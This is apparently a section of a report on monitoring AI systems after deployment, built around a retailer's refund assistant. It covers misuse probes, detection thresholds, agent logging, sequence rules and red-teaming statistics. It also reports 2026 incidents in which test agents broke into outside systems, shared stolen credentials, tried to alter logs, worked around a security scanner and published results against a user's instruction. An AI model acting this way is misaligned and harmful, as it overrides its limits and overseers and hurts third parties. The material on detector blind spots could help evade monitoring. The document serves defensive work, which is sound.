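Google developed its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, which cost over 10,000 times as much to run.

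| Test material | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had reworded | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

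Simpler probes failed on long prompts. One that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two detectors. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends uncertain cases to Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts produced fewer errors than either detector alone, and a cheaper setting made fewer errors than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini. But the published error rates come from test sets, and the 0.7% rate on ordinary prompts would give the retailer 1,400 false alerts a day.

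OpenAI has published less. With GPT-5.6, it added activation-based classifiers to its defences against cyber abuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company warns that its safeguards may block legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to security, but gives no false-positive rate.

None of these systems is proof against people who study a detector in order to evade it.

### Setting the threshold on real traffic

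A detector's false-positive rate depends on the data used to set its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read the internals of four open models. Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions. At that setting, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Real users write more oddly than the people who compile datasets, and the detector gave their prompts higher scores.

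Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false-positive rates back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across 12 families. A text classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime* caught 98%, but it had learned from the same stream of attacks that it later had to catch. The retailer should expect its detection rate for a new kind of attack to be closer to the lower figure.

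Averages also hid severe failures. On one model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of attacks caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all the attacks scored just below the first threshold. A simple measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is caught every attack in that family at a false-positive rate of about 1%, though it caught few attacks of most other kinds. This is a good reason to keep a detector that needs little compute, even if its average performance looks weak.

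Adding examples of a missed attack to a detector's reference set can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of this family to one detector's reference set, its detection rate for the family on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the added family also got worse. The retailer should therefore follow every such update by retesting the detector on each kind of attack it already covers.

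### Looking for the unfamiliar

All these detectors require somebody to have described the problem or collected examples of it in advance. Novelty detection instead looks for departures from normal use. The retailer could compute embeddings for 50,000 conversations that staff have checked, then measure how far each new conversation lies from its tenth-nearest neighbour among them. If 0.1% of normal conversations exceed the threshold, the detector will raise about 200 alerts on an ordinary day. The retailer can adjust the threshold to change the number of alerts, but it can't know what share of previously unseen attacks the detector will catch.

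The method is useful only to the extent that unusual conversations are harmful. Suppose a customer who lives on a boat asks, in a mixture of Welsh and English, whether a kettle will run from a 12-volt battery. The detector flags this harmless question because nothing in the reference set resembles it. Another customer fraudulently requests a refund for an undamaged kettle, saying it arrived cracked and attaching a photograph of somebody else's. Thousands of honest customers have written almost the same words, so the distance between texts cannot reveal the fraud.

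One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested has the same weakness. It compares each prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples, and flags patterns that differ from those of harmless prompts. On three of the four models, attacks from the troublesome family had fewer malicious examples among their closest matches than harmless prompts did. The researchers concluded that the detector measures how far a prompt departs from normal, not whether it is malicious. An alert from a novelty detector is a reason to read the conversation, but treating it as evidence against the customer would mostly punish people who ask unusual questions.

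Analysts can use clustering to look for unfamiliar groups of conversations instead of unfamiliar individual ones. Anthropic introduced a system for this in *Clio* (2024). A language model first extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and another model turns a chosen feature into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then picks a set of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. A language model summarises each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. Staff can browse from general writing help down to help with a dark comedy without reading anyone's messages. The automated audit in OpenAI's more recent deployment simulation serves a similar purpose.

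For the retailer, a new group of conversations about missing sofa screws would appear within days of the first furniture sales. Rare abuse is harder to see because of Clio's privacy protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private information can leak from such summaries, explains that Clio removes groups with few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or few users. If the retailer's 20 daily attacks all used the same story, a daily analysis would drop them. A weekly analysis would include 140 attacks, enough to pass the 50-conversation limit if the algorithm kept them together. Clio could still remove a group created by three fraudsters, however many conversations they held, because it would have too few users.

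### Combining evidence across an account

The false claim about the kettle looks ordinary by itself but may stand out among the customer's other claims. If the average customer reports damaged goods once every two years, about two customers in a million would make four or more reports within two months by chance alone. Frequent buyers will make more reports, so the retailer should compare claims with purchases.

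Repeated alerts also help with the base-rate problem. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster who uses it only for attacks. With the detector from the start of this section, one alert raises the chance that an account is fraudulent from 0.01% to about 1%. If the account's next conversation also raises an alert, the chance rises to 47%, and after a third in a row it is nearly 99%.

The weak point is again the assumption that alerts are independent. If a customer's habit of writing in capitals sets off the detector once, it will probably do so every time. Fraudsters also hold ordinary conversations, so a week without alerts doesn't show that an account is honest. An account with 300 harmless conversations will produce about three false alerts, so the retailer needs to compare the number of alerts with the number of conversations on each account.

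A person can divide a harmful project into requests that each seem innocent and make them in separate conversations, none of which contains enough to justify an alert. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested three ways of detecting such misuse on 336 scenarios. A judge that read each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while a judge that read the 20 most suspicious messages from across all of a user's conversations found 72.0%.

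Their own method, Magnet, found 75.0%. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's answers in each conversation and records which components they supplied. The system keeps one running list per user and raises an alert when the list covers enough of any attack. Harmless conversations and repeated requests add nothing to the list. Staff can see which components led to the alert. The method can't find an attack that no expert has broken down into components.

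The gain from combining conversations is large, but the test covered only two kinds of harm and used a balanced mix of attacks and harmless histories. Based on the published scores, about 95% of Magnet's alerts were real. If exactly half of the scenarios were attacks, its false-positive rate was about 3.6%. If only one account in 10,000 were fraudulent, the same false-positive rate would reduce the share of real alerts to about 0.2%. Account-level detection therefore needs a strict threshold or a second stage as much as other kinds of detection do.

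Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker uses a single account, and they suggest linking accounts through payment details or devices. The retailer could also link accounts by delivery address, although families and student houses share addresses innocently.

An account's history can also determine how closely the company watches it. OpenAI applies a stricter limit on cyber assistance to accounts that it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. The retailer could similarly have a person handle refund requests from accounts with several alerts, while the assistant continues to answer those customers' other questions. A customer whom the detector had wrongly flagged would then wait longer for a refund but wouldn't lose it.

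## Monitoring AI agents that take actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up an order, changing a file or sending money. The retailer's assistant is an agent because it can issue refunds, so it can cause harm even when every message it writes is accurate and polite.

Suppose the assistant may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars without approval. One night it issues 40 refunds of 120 dollars, each in a different customer's conversation, and all 4,800 dollars goes to the same bank account. The cause could be a fraudster, a software bug or an instruction hidden in something the assistant read. Each conversation contains an ordinary request and a suitable reply, so a judge that grades messages will pass all 40. Each refund is within the limit, and no customer has had more than one. The problem shows only when someone groups the refunds by destination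 account.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident during internal testing of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. In one session, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner through steps that could each have looked acceptable. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to assess where a sequence of actions is heading as well as whether each action is allowed.

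Checking actions one at a time also produces many false alarms in long tasks. If a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

### What to record

To find out where the money went, the retailer needs a record of every tool call and its arguments, because a transcript of the conversation doesn't show this. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, and the arguments are the values sent with it.

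| What to record | Entry for one refund | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Conversation identifier and the customer's request | Actions unrelated to the request |
| Tool call | Refund tool, time, assistant version | Actions in an unusual order or at an unusual rate |
| Arguments | Order number, 120 dollars, destination account | Many refunds to one account |
| Permissions | The credential used and the limit in force | Access that the assistant shouldn't have |
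| Approval | Automatic, or the name of an employee | Refunds that needed approval and didn't get it |
| Result | Paid, refused or failed | Repeated attempts after a refusal |

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed framework for governing agents, would also log the agent's goals, plans and confidence. But models' written reasoning has become a less dependable signal, so the record of what the tools did should come first.

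In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said that many of its research workloads had used the same credential for one internal service. When agents share a credential, a login record can't show which of them acted, so each agent should have its own. OpenAI also reported that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors use, but a retailer should still keep its records where the assistant has no permission to change them.

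### Rules over sequences

The simplest sequence rule counts repeated actions. If the retailer flags the third refund to any one account within a day, it will catch the 40-refund case early, with an occasional false alarm when a family shares an account. Other rules check which action came first. The agent should look up an order before refunding it, so a refund without a look-up is suspicious even if it is the only refund that day.

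A rule can also compare an action with the task. Khan and colleagues give the example of a hospital assistant that may open only the records of patients assigned to the clinician making the request. If it starts querying the whole database, the system should halt it and call for a review. The retailer's equivalent is an assistant that opens the orders of customers who aren't in the conversation.

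Monitoring should have a separate rule for rejected actions. If the refund tool rejects a $600 refund and the assistant then issues two $300 refunds for the same order, each is within the limit, but together they pay out the amount the tool rejected.

An agent getting stuck on a task is another warning sign. ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the discussions. The retailer can limit how long its assistant keeps trying, for example by having it hand the customer to a person after five failed look-ups of an order.

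These rules catch only sequences somebody has foreseen. To catch others, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it has done so far, for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

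That evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and the replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. By luck, the command timed out and did no damage.

Reviewing whole trajectories takes more work than counting refunds. The retailer could run the rules on every action and send only the flagged sequences to a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, as with the staged detectors for rare misuse.

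### Limits on what an agent can do

The retailer would do better to prevent the 40 refunds than to detect them. If the refund tool can pay only the card used for the purchase, nobody has to watch for refunds sent elsewhere. This is an example of least privilege, the principle that each agent gets only the access its task requires. Khan and colleagues propose writing such limits as rules that software checks at every tool call, and having a person approve actions that could do serious harm.

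The limit has to be in the tool because the model may ignore its instructions, or the instructions may be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first.

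Good instructions are still worth having, although they don't guarantee safe behavior. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its products.

Somebody also has to check that the limits work. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal its mistake. The retailer could run a program that tries each day to send one dollar to an unapproved test account and raises an alarm if the payment goes through.

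### When to alert, pause or block

Once a rule fires, the right response depends on how quickly the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the assistant issues the 40 refunds five minutes apart, and the rule fires on the third.

| Response | Refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The tool blocks the third refund and any later ones to that account | 2 | 240 dollars |
| Staff receive an alert and stop the refunds 30 minutes later | 8 | 960 dollars |
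| Staff read a report the next morning | 40 | 4,800 dollars |

Blocking suits exact rules, such as a limit on the amount, and irreversible actions. For example, OpenAI's long-running model published some results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only to an internal Slack channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite it.

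A pause is better when the evidence is ambiguous and a delay does little harm. For example, a third refund to the same bank account may be for a family that shares the account, and the family can wait an hour for it. An alert without a pause is enough for errors that staff can easily correct, such as a wrong delivery date.

OpenAI's trajectory monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is reasonable when the user is an employee who doesn't want the agent to misbehave. At the retailer, the user may be the fraudster, so staff have to decide whether the session continues.

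OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for research and testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. But the company aims to send the notification within another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep acting for an hour. During the Hugging Face break-in, an agent shared stolen credentials with others only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from one of the company's servers. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. The retailer needs automatic shutdown for refunds too, since staff won't always answer at night.

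### How long the 2026 incidents lasted

The delays in real incidents have ranged from days to months. In the table, each delay runs from the first unauthorised access until somebody recognised it.

| Incident | First access | Discovery | Delay | Who was told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July | By 16 July | 5 days at most | The public, 16 July |
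| The same break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face, 20 July; the public, 21 July |
| Anthropic's test incidents | April, for the earliest | 23 and 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks | The organisations, from 27 July; the public, 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks | The government, 10 September |

The Medicare dates are the least certain of these, and they don't show who noticed the access or how.

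Hugging Face was the quickest because it was watching for intruders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from noise, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. The company switched to an openly available model on its own computers and advises others to have one ready. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

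Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were involved. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal credentials, and staff traced this to the ExploitGym test. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's server names. Neither company could have linked the attack to the test so quickly without detailed records.

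Even the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July didn't stop the agents at once. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account inside OpenAI's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access that it shouldn't have had. The leaders who handled the July response didn't know how significant this was.
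- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

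OpenAI's detectors had worked two weeks before the break-in. The longer delay was between the first alert and a decision to stop, and better detectors alone wouldn't have shortened it. Even if OpenAI's current monitoring of models' reasoning and actions would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, as the company claims, somebody would still have had to act on the alert. Engineers also improved that monitoring with hindsight, which they won't have in the next case.

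Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

No alert went off at Anthropic, which began searching its old test records on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. If staff had read 2,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about an 8% chance of seeing any of the six. A rule that flags any outside connection from a supposedly sealed environment would have taken few resources to run and raised almost no false alarms.

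A fast response can also limit harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published harmful software in a public library of programs. The library's own security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are extending their monitoring to tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or evaluation. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent interacts with them, and controls that let staff halt every run of a given test at once. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It acknowledges that it would have found the problem sooner by watching the logs in real time, and plans to monitor test transcripts more continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly.

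### Whether monitoring should start before release

None of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved a customer. The break-ins happened during tests, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during training, and the long-running model misbehaved in internal use. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable model with the wrong aims to cause harm during training or internal tests. On this view, monitoring as NIST defines it starts too late, because it begins only once a system is in operation.

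The incidents support him on one point in particular. Both companies had stronger protections on their products than on their tests. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had deliberately left safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove filters that block an agent's actions, but not to remove a monitor that records them and alerts staff. Monitoring is also useful during training. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. Staff monitoring the run at the time could have intervened before the attempts increased.

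Still, the retailer's customers do far more varied things than testers or employees, and they bring problems that no employee would think of. The incidents also arose under unusual conditions, with impossible tasks, very large reasoning budgets and reduced safeguards. They are good evidence of what agents may do under pressure, but they provide little evidence of how often a retailer's assistant will refund the wrong customer. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that real use has to begin on a small scale with close monitoring.

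Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for severe harm from highly capable agents, which can happen before any customer is involved, while the argument from variety applies best to ordinary failures, which only a large number of users will reveal. Neither argument justifies waiting until release to start monitoring, and it is better to start when an agent first gets a tool that can affect anything outside its test environment. If the retailer's engineers mistakenly connect a test copy of the assistant to the real refund system, the 3,000 test conversations can pay out real money, so the alarms need to be on already.

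## Adversarial testing of the live system and its detectors

A program that tries every day to send a dollar to an unapproved account tests one limit in one tool. Continuing red-teaming applies the same idea to the whole deployed system. Testers attack it for as long as it is in service and check whether the detectors flag the attacks.

### Why testing the model is not enough

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teams look for flaws in a model and overlook those that arise from interactions among the model, its users and the systems around it. For example, if the retailer's assistant and website keep separate records of past refunds, a customer could collect the same refund twice by using both. The model has made no mistake, so testing it alone would not reveal the flaw. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model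 Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also points out that text which is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a system from the first proposal until its retirement, with help from legal, policy and subject specialists. They also want red teams to examine the monitoring, because frequent false alarms can lead staff to miss real ones. They don't measure whether broader red teams find more flaws. But the 2026 incidents support their proposal, since Anthropic's models could reach real organisations only because of a mistake in setting up the test environment.

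### Defining the attacker

Before each campaign, the testers should write down the attacker's goal, access and budget. The goal should be specific enough that people can tell afterwards whether the testers achieved it, such as "obtain a refund that the policy doesn't allow" rather than "make the assistant misbehave". To specify access, the retailer can adapt four of the seven attacker types that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe.

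| Attacker | Access | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Sends messages and reads the replies | A customer with one account |
| Persistent user | Sends many messages and learns from the replies | A fraud ring with 50 accounts |
| Author of outside content | Writes text that the assistant later reads | A supplier who writes product pages |
| Insider | Can see or change instructions, records or settings | An employee who edits the refund policy |

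The other three types tamper with training data, model updates or software packages. A retailer that rents its model has to rely partly on its supplier to test for those.

The budget covers working hours, accounts, attempts and money. A failed attack means little if the tester gave up after ten minutes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that for high-risk systems the written plan should specify which tools the attackers may use and whether they may deceive staff.

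### Choosing a live system or a copy

Testers can do damage on a copy of the system without hurting anyone, but they will find only the flaws that the copy reproduces. The copy therefore needs the same instructions, tools, filters and server settings as the real system, with invented customers and fake money. A copy on a single server, for example, wouldn't have shown the routing fault that affected Claude in 2025. Tests on the live system avoid this problem but can pay out real money or expose real customers' data.

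*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes an intermediate option, shadow mode, in which an agent receives real inputs but software blocks its actions. The retailer could run a new version of its assistant this way on today's conversations and record the refunds it would have issued. But customers would still be responding to the old version, so shadow mode can't show how a fraudster would adapt to the new one.

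The retailer should do most of its testing on the copy and run a small, controlled programme on the live system. Live testers should use dedicated test accounts, claim refunds only on orders they placed themselves, and stay under a daily limit of, say, 1,000 dollars. If they come across another customer's details, they should stop and report the exposure without saving anything. One named employee should know when the tests take place and be able to halt them.

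Each test conversation also needs a tag so analysts can exclude it from the failure statistics. The detectors and the staff who read the alerts shouldn't see the tag, or the test won't measure how they treat real attacks.

### Combining programs and experts

Programs can make many attempts quickly. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that an automated tool ran 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours and classified 232 findings as critical. These figures come from the tool's builders and don't show how many separate flaws the findings represent.

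Automated grading can make such totals almost meaningless. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching graders supplied with most of these programs catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. If the retailer ran 7,727 trials and 1% of them succeeded, such a grader would report about 70 real successes and 2,300 false ones. For refunds, a much better test is whether the refund tool paid out money that the policy forbids.

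Human testers are better than automated tools at recognising what would cause harm in practice. According to research reviewed in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), automation widens coverage but lacks the necessary context. For example, a fraud investigator may know that one courier often marks parcels as delivered a day early, which makes some honest complaints look false. The retailer could have programs try known attacks and variations on them every night, leaving experts to explore long or unusual sequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division of work, and recording every tool call during the sessions as well as the final answers.

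### Turning findings into repeatable tests

For each flaw, testers should save the messages, the state of the order and account, the system version and the result. Engineers can then reproduce the flaw, fix it and add the attack to a set of tests that every new version must pass.

Each test should be run more than once because the assistant's replies vary. *AVISE* (2026) cites a finding that most security-testing frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Suppose an attack worked 20% of the time before a fix. If the fix did nothing, the attack would still fail in a single run 80% of the time, but it would fail in fourteen runs in a row only 4.4% of the time. Fourteen failed attacks in a row are therefore reasonable evidence that the fix worked.

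Each test also needs some honest requests that resemble the attack. If engineers stop a gift-card fraud by making the assistant refuse all gift-card refunds, it will also refuse legitimate claims. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" if nobody tracks the findings and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack separately. To do this, the retailer can hide some kinds of attack from its engineers. It should also track how many new flaws the testers find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated attacker partly on how much its discoveries differ from known attacks and how reliably they can be repeated. Experts check a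 sample of the discoveries for false positives.

### Yearly exercises and bug bounties

Suppose the retailer pays for 60 days of expert work a year. If five experts spend 12 days on one annual exercise, they have time to learn the system and follow complicated leads. But if a flaw appears at a random time, the next exercise will be six months away on average. Using five of the 60 days each month cuts the average delay to about 15 days, though each session will be shallower. Nightly automated tests cut it to half a day. These figures assume that the first round of testing after the flaw appears will find it.

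| | Yearly exercise | Continuing red-teaming | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One large fee, known in advance | Staff and computing throughout the year | A reward for each valid report, plus staff time to check all reports |
| Depth | High, if the experts have enough time | Low for nightly programs, higher for expert sessions | Varies with the outsiders who take part |
| Freshness | Can be out of date after the next change | Hours to weeks | Unpredictable |

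A mixture would suit the retailer best. It could run automated tests every night, use four expert days a month and save the remaining 12 days for one longer investigation.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders only if they report flaws under published rules. This brings in people with different skills, languages and habits. But the company usually doesn't know how many people tried, so a month without reports is weak evidence of safety. The reward also has to be large enough relative to what the flaw is worth, since someone who can use it to steal $5,000 a week has little financial reason to report it for $500.

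Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report forms, rules of engagement, and safe harbour protection for researchers who follow the rules in good faith. They also propose centres that pass reports on to other affected organisations, which would help when many companies use the same flawed model.

### Testing detectors with planted cases

The retailer can plant known attacks in the live traffic to measure how often its detectors flag them. These attacks should arrive by the same route as customers' messages, so that they also test the record-keeping and the alert system. For each attack, staff record whether an alert appeared and how long it took.

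Suppose the detectors catch 51 of 60 planted cases, a detection rate of 85%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a rate measured on a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Here the interval runs from about 74% to 92%. If the retailer's 20 daily attacks are as easy to detect as the planted ones, the detectors miss between two and five of them on an average day. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 200 planted cases.

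The interval allows for chance but not for badly chosen cases. A detector learns the wording and structure of its training examples, so it will do well on planted cases that resemble them. Suppose 40 of the 60 cases are reworded training examples, and fraud investigators who have never seen the training data wrote the other 20. The detector catches 39 of the 40 and 12 of the 20. The overall rate is still 85%, but the rate on unfamiliar attacks is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%. The lower rate is a better guide to how the detector will handle a new kind of fraud.

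*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a method that Mills proposed in 1972. Engineers add artificial defects to a program, and the share that testers find indicates what share of the real defects they have found. In the same way, if the retailer's staff confirm 17 real attacks among a day's alerts and the detection rate is 85%, there were probably about 20 attacks. Later critics objected that artificial defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the retailer's detectors catch only 60% of real attacks, for example, there were about 28.

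The retailer should therefore have people outside the detector team write the planted cases, and base some of them on confirmed frauds that the detectors missed. Once engineers have used a case to improve a detector, that case is training data, so they need new cases to measure the detection rate again.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between separate searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

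Suppose one red team finds 24 flaws in the retailer's assistant and another finds 20, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, its 20 are half of the total:

estimated total = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40.

Together the teams know of 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 flaws, so about eight remain undiscovered. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. The total would be 48 with 10 shared flaws and 34 with 14.

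The calculation requires both teams to search the same version of the system without comparing notes, so they should work on identical frozen copies. If engineers fixed the flaws the first team found before the second team started, the two lists would have no flaws in common and the formula would divide by zero.

The calculation also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Teams with similar training and tools tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose both teams send only typed messages, and the assistant has 40 flaws in handling those and another 20 in handling photographs. The calculation could give 40, although the true total is 60.

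Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA. The number of defects in each document was already known, and the typical estimate was too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based on past experience.

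For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife. Its simplest form counts the flaws that only one of k teams found, multiplies that count by (k − 1)/k, and adds the result to the number of known flaws. If four teams know of 32 flaws, and 12 of those were each found by only one team, the estimated total is 32 + 12 × 3/4, or 41. The inspectors read documents rather than attacking an AI system, but red teams' findings overlap for the same reasons. The retailer has only two teams, so its estimate of eight remaining flaws is probably too low.

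Bug bounty reports can serve the same purpose. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats each batch of reports from outside testers as another capture and estimates the total number of bugs from how much the batches overlap. Fixing flaws between batches would distort the estimate, so the retailer would need to account for the fixes.

A count of undiscovered flaws doesn't show how often customers will encounter them. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next conversation will show a new type of failure by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If six failure types each appear exactly once in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, that chance is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. At about 200,000 conversations a day, about 400 would show a failure type not seen in the sample.

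Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, and testers can check the limit after every session. The method uses the same kind of betting argument as the tests that allow continuous monitoring. They tried it on about 5,000 coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. In repeated draws from this collection, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%. A version that used automated labels needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions.

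Even 10% would be far too high for the retailer, although a support assistant may have fewer ways to fail than a coding agent. The method also needs sessions that represent real use, or a known way to correct for any difference from it, so it suits random customer conversations better than red-team attacks.

### What a report should contain

Readers can't judge an adversarial test from a statement that testers found no serious problems. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. The retailer's report on one campaign might contain the following.

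| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 41, with its instructions, tools and filters, on a frozen copy |
| Attacker and goal | A customer with no inside knowledge who seeks a refund that isn't owed |
| Budget | 4,000 automated conversations; two experts, each running one five-day campaign |
| Grading rule | Success if the refund tool pays an amount that the policy forbids |
| Failures | 12 of 4,000 automated conversations; one of two expert campaigns; four separate flaws |
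| Detection | Alerts for 9 of the 12 successful automated attacks |
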